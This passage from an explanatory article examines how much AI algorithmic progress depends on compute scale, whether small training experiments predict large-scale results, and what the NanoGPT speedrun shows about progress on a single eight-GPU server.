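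Because the gains multiply, it is natural to compare their shares using logarithms. The switch to Transformers then accounts for 72% of the total and the Chinchilla correction for 16%, so the two scale-dependent changes account for 88%. These numbers come from the revised paper. The first version put the two changes' share at 91% when extended to the largest runs of 2025. It gave a total of 6,930×, which also appears in the abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference.

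If the extrapolation is right, a small group with one server can still get the full 3,360× gain, missing only the further gains that appear in larger runs. The team could explain less than 100× at about 10^15 FLOP, but the eight-H100 server does that much computation in a third of a second. It could finish a run of 1.3×10^22 FLOP, large enough for the full 3,360×, in about seven weeks.

But Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 estimate extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Over that distance, small errors in the exponents change the estimate a lot. When the team changed the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the loss at 10^16 FLOP to its measured value, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. Without that constraint, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×.

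The LSTMs may also have performed worse than they could have. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but the team found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. The team's exponent for Transformers agrees with an independent study's range of 0.092 to 0.106, but the LSTM exponent has no comparable check. Better settings might make the LSTM curve steeper and shrink the estimated gain. Similarly, researchers long considered plain gradient descent much worse than Adam for training Transformers, until later work found settings that nearly closed the gap.

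The original Transformer paper allows a rough comparison at a scale between the small experiments and the 2023 estimate. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) compares that paper's smaller Transformer, which took 3.3×10^18 FLOP to train, with an older translation system that took 7.7×10^19 FLOP and performed slightly worse. That is a gain of at least 23×, compared with the roughly 90× that the LSTM fits imply at the same scale. This is only weak evidence that the fitted gain is too high, because the task was different and the older system was not an LSTM.

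### Why measured progress depends on the reference method

If gains depend on scale, statistics can show progress when nobody has invented anything. Gundlach and colleagues consider a laboratory that trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with more compute. The efficiency of its methods grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. The same models show no progress when measured against an ordinary Transformer, because their advantage stays at 2×, the value the researchers assume for mixture-of-experts at every scale.

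Ho and colleagues' method treats this growth as a steady flow of new algorithms. The main method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also assumes that innovations raise the line that plots ability against compute without making it steeper. Testing this assumption would require comparing old and new methods at several fixed compute budgets, which the paper leaves for future work.

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, therefore tries to count the innovations directly. He estimates that changes to the learning algorithm itself, excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have probably improved training efficiency by less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year. He roughly attributes up to 3× to mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5× to the smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and another 2× to innovations they left out. He counts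 better data, methods for handling long texts, more efficient use of chips and post-training separately. Byrnes says he is not an expert and wrote the post quickly, so his estimates are informed guesses.

Byrnes checks it against nanochat, a public program for training small language models. According to its creator, nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge questions after three hours of training on eight H100s, at a cost of $73. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000, roughly 600 times as much. Byrnes suggests that the 600× drop could be the product of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from using chips more efficiently and 8× from better data, though other splits would fit equally well.

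*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a similar figure, a 700-fold fall between 2019 and 2026 in the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss, but attributes the fall to algorithmic progress. Faster chips also shorten training, so the true algorithmic gain could be much smaller. Under Byrnes's split, algorithms and data together still account for a 40× gain, at a scale that anyone with a single server can reach in an afternoon.

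### Which changes help a small model

Sanderson and colleagues tested individual innovations on versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, training each for 50,000 steps. They expected some innovations to help at every scale and others mainly in large models. The table shows the compute-equivalent gains they report, where a figure below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

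| Innovation | Expected to help | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | At every scale | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position embedding | At every scale | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | At every scale | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| These three together | At every scale | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | Mainly in large models | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Mainly in large models | 0.52× | 0.96× |

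In the smaller model, the three changes that should help at every scale gave a combined gain of 3.5×. This was close to the product of their separate gains, which was not the case in the early-style Transformer. Sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier ones, nearly doubled the compute needed, so a group that tested it only at this size would have rejected it.

The comparison is too small to establish how any of these gains change with scale. Doubling the size of the model roughly halved the combined gain from the supposedly scale-independent changes. These changes might help less in larger models, or the drop might come from stopping both models after the same number of steps, well before training was complete.

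The figures for the larger model are also inconsistent. Multi-query and sparse attention ended with losses of 3.535 and 3.418, both lower than the unmodified model's 3.542, so by the paper's definition their gains should be above 1. Sparse attention may already have been useful at 110 million parameters.

Counting FLOP also leaves out some practical benefits. FlashAttention barely changed the number of training steps needed, but it cut training time from 106 to 83 minutes for the smaller model and from 484 to 320 minutes for the larger one. A speedup like this helps a group with few chips in the same way that having more chips would.

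### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of a Transformer's layers with many smaller networks, called experts. A router selects a few experts to process each token. The model can therefore have many more parameters without doing more arithmetic per token, although all its parameters still take up memory.

Gundlach and colleagues assumed that a mixture-of-experts design gives a 2× gain at any scale. Tian, Chen and colleagues trained more than 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group for *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) and found that the gain grows with compute. For a model that uses about 3% of its experts at a time, their fitted formula gives a gain of roughly 3× at 10^18 FLOP, 4.5× at 10^20 and 7× at 10^22.

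The researchers checked the largest figure by training two models on the same trillion tokens: an ordinary Transformer with 6.1 billion parameters, and a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters that used only 0.85 billion for each token. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the computation. This figure is much better supported than the LSTM comparison because the researchers trained models near the scale the estimate applies to.

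Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, also found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over ordinary Transformers grows with model size and training budget. But Forethought, a research organisation, estimates that their results imply a 20× gain at 10^20 FLOP, more than four times what Tian and colleagues' formula gives.

A commenter on *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a forum post announcing Gundlach and colleagues' paper, suggests why older estimates were lower. A mixture-of-experts model works best with more training text per active parameter (each parameter it uses at a time) than an ordinary model does. The commenter cites a study in which using one expert in eight gave a 3× gain but required three times as much text per active parameter. A comparison that trains both models at the ordinary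 model's best ratio of text to active parameters will underestimate the gain.

These results suggest that Byrnes's estimate of 10× for large runs is too low, since mixture-of-experts models alone provide 7×, which leaves little for other innovations. At 10^18 FLOP, the same formula is consistent with his estimate of 3×.

Gundlach and colleagues' list stops in 2023, so it also omits recent work on reasoning and reinforcement learning. They cite an estimate that the gain from the first reasoning models equaled that from a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although these models also cost more to run. Nobody has measured how this gain changes with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that it probably grows, because in reinforcement learning a model must sometimes succeed at a task to learn from its successes, and a very small model may never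 succeed.

### Progress with compute held constant

Forethought's 2026 article also estimates how fast algorithms would have improved if training runs had not grown. It uses the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, in which efficiency at the frontier rose by a factor of 21,400 between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency rises by a factor of only 155, doubling about every 13 months.

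The revised fits hardly change the result at 10^18 FLOP. They give about 60× for the switch to Transformers and 2.6× for the scale-independent changes, or roughly 160× in total.

Most of this gain came from the switch to Transformers, so a doubling time gives a misleading impression of steady progress. At a constant level of compute, the value of that switch does not grow over time. If it accounts for 60× of the 155×, everything else contributes about 2.6× over eight years, or a doubling roughly every six years. Counting mixture-of-experts models as 3× instead of 2× would raise the remainder to about 4×, still far below the usual estimates of algorithmic progress.

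People who already use the Transformer cannot gain again from switching to it. On these figures, they could expect slow progress from small improvements, unless they found another design with a similarly large advantage. One such jump in about a decade is too little history to estimate how likely another is.

The calculation estimates how much the known innovations helped at 10^18 FLOP, but researchers chose most of those innovations for larger models. The server can perform 10^18 FLOP in about five minutes, so people with one server could do larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on data, so the calculation leaves out what may be the largest source of gains for small models.

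### Better data as a rival explanation

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Millidge compares Llama 2, released by Meta in 2023, with Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025. He writes that their designs are practically identical but Qwen3 performs far better. He attributes the difference almost entirely to Qwen3's larger and more carefully chosen data, which includes text generated by other models to teach mathematics, programming and other skills that benchmarks measure.

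Millidge admits that he relies on experience and has no detailed evidence. To help settle the matter, he suggests training old and new designs on old and new data with the same amount of compute. Patel and Han later ran almost exactly this experiment, as described earlier, and found a larger gain from data than from models.

The two separate gains multiply to 44×, but when Patel and Han compared the oldest model and data directly with the newest, they found an improvement of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years. As in the ablations, multiplying the separate gains overstates the total. The measured improvement is still a doubling about every 18 months, much faster than the remainder in the constant-compute calculation, and it does not include the switch to Transformers.

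Researchers disagree partly because they measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues measure loss on ordinary web text, so training on textbooks and solved problems might not lower it much even if it taught the model useful skills. Patel and Han score models on mostly multiple-choice questions, which models answer better after training on educational text. Better data could therefore explain most of the improvement on such tests even if scale-dependent algorithms explain most of the improvement in loss. Epoch AI thinks both explanations are important but is not convinced that either accounts for all of the measured progress.

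Getting better data can take a lot of compute, because distillation relies on a larger model that has already been trained. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of a larger model called BERT and took only 3% as much compute to train. This is a large gain for anyone who already has the larger model, but it does not show that they could have trained the smaller one with so little compute without it.

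Filtering web text has no such requirement, and there is evidence that it helps small runs most. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) made five filtered versions of a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They trained models of different sizes on the unfiltered sample and on each filtered version, repeating the text many times. The unfiltered sample gave the worst results when compute was low. It gave the best results only with enough compute and in models with at least 330 million parameters. In a model with 15 million parameters, four of the five filtered versions still gave better results than the unfiltered sample after 100 billion tokens of training.

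A small model can learn only some of what is in its training text, so the choice of text matters more than it does for a large model. Patel and Han give the same explanation for why their gains from better data might shrink in larger models. They also think their experiment understates the value of improvements to the models, since many of these mainly prevented large training runs from failing.

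The amount of compute at which filtering stops helping depends on how much text is available. Mohri and colleagues predict that for a collection of 240 trillion tokens, using no filter may become best at around 10^30 FLOP, about 40 million times what the server could perform in three months. Filtering should therefore still help people with one server and plenty of web text. With only a few hundred million tokens, they could reach the point where filtering hurts. The server could train a 330-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, made up of repeats of such a small collection, in less than a day.

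## Whether small tests predict results at large scale

A team that can train only small models can misjudge a new method in two ways. It may adopt a method whose advantage fades as models grow, or reject one that would have helped a larger model. Mohri and colleagues found examples of both. Their filters improved small models but made large ones worse when those had enough training. Adding web pages with their words in random order to the training data made a model with 15 million parameters worse, but most of these mixtures improved a model with 330 million parameters when it had enough training, perhaps because it could still learn which words tend to appear together.

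### How small runs produced the wrong scaling law

The best-known case of small experiments misleading researchers concerns how to divide compute between model size and training text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained Transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting the embeddings that turn tokens into lists of numbers. They concluded that the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27, where C is training compute. By this rule, a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model 5.4 times as large but use only 1.9 times as much text.

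Developers trained very large models on relatively little text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both trained on only about 300 billion tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) then reported results from more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. One of its three analyses compared models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets between 6×10^18 and 3×10^21 FLOP. At a given budget, a very small model has too few parameters to learn much from its text, and a very large one is trained on too little text, so a size in between gives the lowest loss. This best size grew as C^0.49, where C is the compute budget, and the other two analyses gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.46. Parameters and text should therefore grow at about the same rate as compute increases.

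To test the new rule, the researchers trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as training Gopher, which was four times as large, but Chinchilla beat both Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tests.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the earlier mistake partly to the learning rate, which developers usually lower gradually over a training run. Kaplan and colleagues had spread this decline over about 130 billion tokens. When they measured a model's loss after far fewer tokens, its learning rate was still high, so its loss was higher than it would have been in a shorter run with the decline timed to finish at that point.

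Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They reproduced the 2020 result with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, then corrected one suspected fault at a time. The table shows how the exponent for model size changed on one of their two text collections.

| Method | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 method | 0.84 |
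| Also counting the last layer's compute | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warmup | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning rate's decline to the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the settings for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

The exponent starts above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues first measured 0.88 and then corrected it for batch size, the number of tokens a model processes between updates to its parameters.

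The faults mattered most in small models. The last layer, which computes a probability for every possible next token, accounts for about 10% of the compute in the larger models but about 90% in the smallest. The warmup, when the learning rate rises from near zero at the start of training, lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model Kaplan and colleagues trained. The smallest models should have used less text than that in total. The batches were also so large that a small model was adjusted only a few hundred times. The learning rate's decline, which Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed, made little difference.

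Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, showed that the way parameters are counted can greatly change the result. They trained five models with 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters. When they counted all the parameters, the exponent relating optimal model size to compute was 0.49, close to Chinchilla's. When they left out the embeddings, as Kaplan and colleagues had done, the same runs gave 0.74. Embeddings make up a large share of a tiny model and almost none of a huge one, so leaving them out makes model size appear to grow faster than it does.

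Small runs were therefore enough to find the right law. The final fit by Porian and colleagues used runs of at most about 2.6×10^19 FLOP. It predicted the best model size to within 15% when extrapolated 23,000-fold to Chinchilla's training compute. The fit and the search for good settings together took 3.6×10^20 FLOP, or about 31 hours on the eight-H100 server, compared with 13 months for the original Chinchilla experiments.

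Porian and colleagues already knew the answer, so they could keep looking for faults until they reached it. But they found a warning sign that researchers could have used in 2020. With well-tuned settings, the lowest loss at each computing budget followed a smooth curve that correctly predicted the loss of a larger run, whereas curves from the faulty settings predicted larger runs poorly.

A simple comparison at small scale would have missed the problem, because the Chinchilla correction gives a gain of only about 1.2× at 10^20 FLOP, according to fits by Gundlach and colleagues. A small team would have had to measure how the best model size changes over a range of compute budgets to discover it.

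### Why small models need more tuning

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that small experiments seem unreliable mainly because researchers choose poor training settings, such as the learning rate and batch size. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on models with up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 random combinations of settings at each size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 combinations the law was clear but imprecise, and they needed 256 to fit it accurately.

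Larger models are less sensitive to the choice of settings. Among random combinations of settings, 7.9% came close to the best possible loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries a few combinations at each size will therefore tend to underestimate how well the small models can perform, which distorts the slope of the scaling curve.

A small team can do this tuning. According to Lourie and colleagues, a 4-million-parameter model trains in under an hour on one chip, so a team with eight chips could try 256 combinations in at most 32 hours. Unless both methods are tuned this thoroughly, a new method can outperform an old one simply because its inventors tuned it more carefully.

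Lourie and colleagues also used their approach to test whether a Transformer should rescale its numbers before or after each layer, a question that once took researchers years to settle. Their small experiments showed that rescaling before the layer, now the usual choice, works better as models grow. They still advise against relying on exact forecasts of loss, because small errors compound when researchers extend the curves.

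### Optimisers whose advantage shrinks

An optimiser is the rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training. AdamW has long been the standard, but papers often claim that newer optimisers train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimisers on models from 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, tuning each optimiser separately.

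Much of the rival optimisers' claimed advantage over AdamW came from weak baselines. Several papers had compared their optimiser with AdamW at a learning rate taken from GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with about 100 million parameters. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW.

The remaining advantage also shrank as models grew. The best optimisers adjust whole tables of parameters together instead of treating each number separately. They were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models but only about 1.1 times as fast on models ten times as large, with 1.2 billion parameters. A team that tested only the smallest models would therefore have overestimated the gain on larger ones. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon, one of these optimisers, would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

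Stopping a test early can mislead in the same way. Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves for two optimisers can cross several times as the learning rate falls, so the optimiser that is ahead halfway through a run may be behind by the end.

In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) suspect that the shrinking gains come from poor settings in the larger models. Most teams lack the compute for hundreds of trial runs with a billion-parameter model, so they need a rule for adapting the settings that worked in a small one.

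### Carrying settings over to a larger model

The maximal update parametrisation, or muP, is such a rule for networks of different widths. The width is roughly the number of values each layer passes to the next. To compute one output, a layer multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight, one of the model's parameters, and adds the products.

Before training, the weights are random, so positive and negative products partly cancel and the typical size of the sum grows only as √n. To keep the outputs the same size in a wider network, the initial weights must shrink as 1/√n. During training, the optimiser changes the weights in a pattern that matches the inputs. The effects of these changes mostly add up instead of cancelling, so their sum grows as n, and each change must shrink as 1/n. With AdamW, the size of each change depends mainly on the learning rate, so the learning rate must also shrink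 as 1/n. In the last layer, the initial weights shrink as 1/n too.

For example, suppose a network with a width of 256 trains best at a learning rate of 0.008. For a network with a width of 4,096, muP divides the learning rate of the inner layers by 16, to 0.0005, and makes their initial weights a quarter as large. Keeping the learning rate at 0.008 could make training unstable. Qiu and colleagues write that researchers have used muP to transfer settings to models orders of magnitude larger without retuning.

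Qiu and colleagues worked out the equivalent rules for newer optimisers. With these rules, Muon and two similar optimisers trained models about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at every size from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When the team left the settings unscaled, the advantage quickly disappeared.

This does not fully explain the result of Wen and colleagues, because they fitted a formula for the best settings rather than simply reusing those from their small models. They checked the formula with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, where its settings came within 0.003 of the best loss. But they describe this check only for AdamW, so they may have tuned the other optimizers less well. The Chinese model Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, was trained with a version of Muon. This shows that Muon works at that scale, but not that AdamW would have been slower. The eight-H100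 server could repeat the longest 1.2-billion-parameter run by Wen and colleagues in about five days, so a small team could settle the question for models of that size.

The rules have several limits:

- The mathematics describes what happens as width approaches infinity. At realistic widths, Qiu and colleagues found that the best learning rate still drifted for some optimisers, although extra steps to control the size of each change reduced the problem.
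- Making a network deeper requires another rule, and researchers have proposed different versions of it.
- The derivation assumes a constant batch size and number of training steps, but larger models usually train for longer. Qiu and colleagues had to find by experiment how to scale weight decay, a setting that keeps the weights small.

Even a perfect version of muP would only make comparisons between methods fairer. A team would still have to find out which method improves faster with scale.

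### Extending fitted curves

Extending a curve fitted to smaller runs can predict a single method's large-scale results well. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) gives the example of developers who accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models that used a thousandth of the compute. Comparing two methods is harder, because the difference between their curves can be smaller than the error in either one.

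In *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) trained more than 250 models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters and fitted the usual scaling law separately for each of five optimisers. Very different sets of constants fit the same runs almost equally well, so the fitted values don't reliably show which optimiser will do better at larger scale. The lowest possible loss, E, should be the same for all five, but the fits gave 2.11 for AdamW and 1.90 for Muon. Taken literally, this difference would give Muon a large advantage in the biggest runs, while Muon's lower exponents would suggest that AdamW improves faster. The forecast for Muon at 7 billion parameters may also depend on poorly determined constants.

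Volkova and colleagues get more stable results by using the same exponents and the same E for every optimiser and giving each optimiser two multipliers, one for parameters and one for tokens. If an optimiser makes a model behave as though it had 1.1 times the parameters and 1.2 times the tokens, its compute-equivalent gain is 1.1 × 1.2 = 1.32× at every scale. This formula extrapolated better in their tests, which is some evidence that the gains change little over this range. But it can't show whether an advantage will fade in much larger models, because it assumes that every gain is the same at all scales.

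### Choosing training data with small models

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of whether small models can identify good training data. The researchers trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 text collections, with three random starting points. They then checked, for every pair of collections, whether the one that gave better test scores in a small model also did so in the largest. With 150-million-parameter models, it did for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

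The eight-H100 server could compare all 25 collections in about 29 hours at 150 million parameters, but would need 54 days at 1 billion. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting curves to results from several model sizes, but none led to better choices for the same amount of compute.

Some of the wrong choices were due to chance. Repeated runs of the same large model could differ by about 2 percentage points, enough to reverse a close result. The choice of measure also matters, because a small model gets many questions wrong whichever text it was trained on. Magnusson and colleagues instead measured the probability the model gave to the correct answer. On five common benchmarks, this let them pick the better collection more than 80% of the time with 0.01% of the compute of the full-size runs, or about 20 seconds per collection on the server.

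Their setup used the same settings for every collection at a given size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that this can lead to choosing the wrong collection, because each one has its own best settings. They compared a web collection with a version of it with duplicates removed more strictly. Slightly increasing the learning rate changed which one produced the better model.

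Wang and colleagues' remedy is to train the small models at a learning rate no more than about a thirtieth of the usual one. If η is the learning rate, one training step changes the test loss by roughly −aη + bη², where a measures how well training on the text moves the model towards lower test loss and b reflects the curvature of the loss. When η is very small, the second term almost vanishes and the ranking depends on a alone. They ranked 23 collections of training text this way with a 125-million-parameter model. The ranking had a correlation above 0.95 with the results of 1-billion-parameter models tuned separately for each collection.

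But for some decisions about data, the best choice changes with even a small difference in model size. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) describes models trained repeatedly on the same Wikipedia-based text. A model with 35 million parameters did better with 36 repetitions than with 24, but at 80 million parameters, the loss was 0.139 lower with 24 repetitions than with 36.

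Measuring the smaller model more carefully would not have predicted this reversal. Suppose method A beats method B by 0.05 in a small model. B will win in the larger model if the gap shifts by more than 0.05 in its favour, and no number of tests at the small size can measure that shift. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* likewise concludes that researchers have to run some larger experiments to know whether small ones are a reliable guide. A team with one server should therefore test its best ideas at several sizes, including the largest it can run.

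### How large a gain a small test can detect

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that leading companies often find improvements equivalent to about 1.2× more compute, sometimes 2× and occasionally 10×. The small gains are hard to detect because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Qiu and colleagues cite estimates that loss falls as a power of compute, with an exponent as low as 0.05. At that rate, a 1.2× gain lowers the loss by 0.9%, a 2× gain by 3.4% and a 10× gain by 11%.

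Tuning errors can easily be larger. In Porian and colleagues' smallest runs, correcting the warmup and tuning the other settings each lowered the loss by up to 0.5. A badly tuned comparison at that scale could hide a 10× gain or make a useless method look excellent.

While working on GPT-4.5, Alex Paino observed that many ideas that looked good in small tests failed in large ones. Luck may explain part of this. If a laboratory screens hundreds of ideas and keeps those with the best results, some will have done well by luck and would do worse in a second test even at the same size. Repeating the small test would catch these failures with little compute. It would not catch methods whose advantage shrinks with scale, and Paino's remark does not show how common each kind of failure was.

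Davidson argued that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though laboratories can run few tests at the size of their largest models. Henry Josephson, who worked on the GPT-2 experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, replies in a guest post for Epoch AI that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. He thinks tests of that size reveal scale-dependent improvements that people with less compute would miss.

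The Transformer, the most important scale-dependent improvement on record, showed its advantage in very small runs. Epoch AI reports that Gundlach and colleagues found it was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16 FLOP. The server could do the larger run in about ten seconds, so someone who had thought of the Transformer could have seen both a large gain and its growth with scale using almost no compute.

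Large budgets still make such discoveries easier. Forethought points out that even a badly built Transformer would now clearly beat an LSTM, because its advantage at the frontier is so large. With little compute, the advantage is smaller, so researchers have to build and tune the new method well to detect it.

### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Small tests are less reliable for methods that train a model to reason, because a weak model may never succeed and the test may then show no benefit. Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at each problem. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 47% (1 − 0.99^64), so the model can learn from nearly half of the problems. If a weaker model has only a 0.01% chance per attempt, it can learn from fewer than one problem in 150. A team that had only the weaker model might conclude that the method does not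 work.

Forethought notes that several studies support the concern that small tests may not predict results at large scale. In these studies, small models stopped improving at a much lower level than larger models trained for longer, and did not learn a wide enough range of behaviour. The evidence is not conclusive.

Measuring how the compute-equivalent gain from reinforcement learning changes with scale would be difficult. Reinforcement learning comes after several other stages of training, so researchers would have to decide what to hold constant in each. Much of its value probably comes from helping models with tasks unlike those they practised on, and Forethought knows of no clear public measure of this benefit.

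A small team can make the problems easy enough that its model sometimes solves them. This would show whether the learning procedure works, but not how much it would help a stronger model solve harder problems.

The team could also start with a capable model that someone else has trained. Pretraining accounts for most of the compute. Wen and colleagues cite figures in which it makes up over 95% of the training cost of DeepSeek-V3, and note that the reinforcement learning later used to produce the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 cost much less. People with a copy of a strong model could therefore test ideas about reasoning that would look worthless on any model they could train themselves.

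## What people with small budgets have found

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on one eight-H100 server. It began in 2024 and provides a detailed record of what people can discover with that much hardware. Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), a model must reach a loss of 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. Contestants can change the model, the optimiser and the code, but not the training text. They must also repeat the run enough times to show that the result isn't luck.

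The first entry came from Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had reproduced the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. Training took 45 minutes and 10 billion tokens. By early 2025, contestants needed three minutes and 0.73 billion tokens. In June 2026 the record was 77.34 seconds (Wang, 2026), 35 times as fast as the first run. At that speed, the server could train more than 1,000 such models a day, not counting the time each program takes to start.

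Five early records gave the largest savings:

| Date | Main change | Minutes before | Minutes after | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Better learning rate, rotary position embedding | 45 | 31.4 | 1.43× |
| October 2024 | Muon, a new optimiser | 31.4 | 24.9 | 1.26× |
| October 2024 | Several design changes, including rescaled queries and keys in attention | 22.3 | 15.2 | 1.47× |
| November 2024 | Extra connections that carry information past layers | 10.8 | 8.2 | 1.32× |
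| November 2024 | FlexAttention, a software tool for faster attention over long texts | 7.2 | 5.03 | 1.43× |

Together these five made training five times as fast, and all the other records made it another seven times as fast.

Most of the saving came from doing less arithmetic, so little of it depended on chip efficiency, which has a fixed ceiling. Gundlach estimates in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* that using the chips more efficiently contributed only about 1.1× over the whole contest, because Karpathy's code already used them well.

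### How the gains have changed

The first 19 records took less than eight months and cut training time from 45 minutes to 3.1. The next 63 took 15 months and cut training time by a further 57%, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. None of these 63 records reduced the time by more than 8%, and the average reduction was a little over 1%.

Progress also came in bursts. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, then fell by about 20% in three months. Someone watching in June 2025 might have wrongly concluded that contestants had run out of ideas.

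To see whether improvements were becoming harder to find, METR estimated how many hours people had worked on each record. It interviewed two leading contributors and had a language model estimate the effort behind every code change. The total was about 1,650 hours, or roughly a year of work for one person. Each 1% improvement took a little over an hour of work up to about record 19, and about 16 hours after that.

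Each 1% improvement then took about 16 hours, even as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. This surprised METR, which had expected the hours needed to keep rising and doubts that they would stay level over a wider range. Returns dropped sharply once, when contestants had used most of the methods they could borrow, and then held steady.

These hours are rough estimates. The language model's estimates for six records were about 37% below what the contributors reported, so METR scaled up all of the model's estimates. The total also omits the work behind published papers and general thinking about the contest, which one contributor estimated at about 500 hours.

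A late record can take a lot of work. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three Yale students tried a couple of dozen changes and found one that worked, saving 0.6 seconds. In a Transformer, each attention layer adds its output to the information a token already carries, and part of that output repeats what is already there. The students let each attention head learn how much of the repeated part to subtract. This added only 36 parameters and reduced the number of training steps from 1,440 to 1,410.

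This small gain was measurable because the runs were short. Without the new method, removing 30 steps raised the loss by 0.0037, while repeated runs of the same program typically differed from their average by about 0.0014. At that level of noise, ten runs each of an old and a new version are enough to detect a gain of about 1%. Together, the 20 runs take less than half an hour of training.

The short runs also led the students to reject methods that might work in longer ones. Several optimisers failed because they rely on slow-moving averages, which need more than 1,500 steps to become useful.

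### Borrowed ideas and uncounted costs

In an earlier analysis, METR (2026) used an AI model to help sort the first 77 records by where their ideas came from. Methods taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, compared with 3.0 times for methods that contestants adapted from other work and 1.6 times for methods they invented.

The full 35-fold speedup overstates what contestants discovered, because they started with a design close to GPT-2's and could add five years of other people's research, much of it from large companies. Of the first 20 records, only one introduced an original invention, Muon.

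About a third of the later records were inventions, so the period after January 2025 is a better guide to what people can find on a small budget. A 57% cut in training time over 15 months means training became about twice as fast each year. This is somewhat faster than the 1.57× a year that Patel and Han measured in small runs, although their figure includes gains from better data and the contest keeps the data fixed. Some of the speedup probably depends on tuning for one model size and one target loss.

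The improvements help somewhat larger models. The contest has a second track for a model with 350 million parameters, where Gundlach found that most of the progress came from adopting changes made for the smaller model. He also found similar but slightly smaller gains at 1.5 billion parameters. Jordan agrees that some of the methods, especially those that restrict what the network can do, are unlikely to work in much larger models.

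The two contributors METR interviewed had worked on 25 of the 82 records. Each had spent about $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records. They did most of their experiments on a single chip and used a full server only for final tests. One told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." They spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One of them tried about 30 ideas over three days, and only one, a new form of attention, worked.

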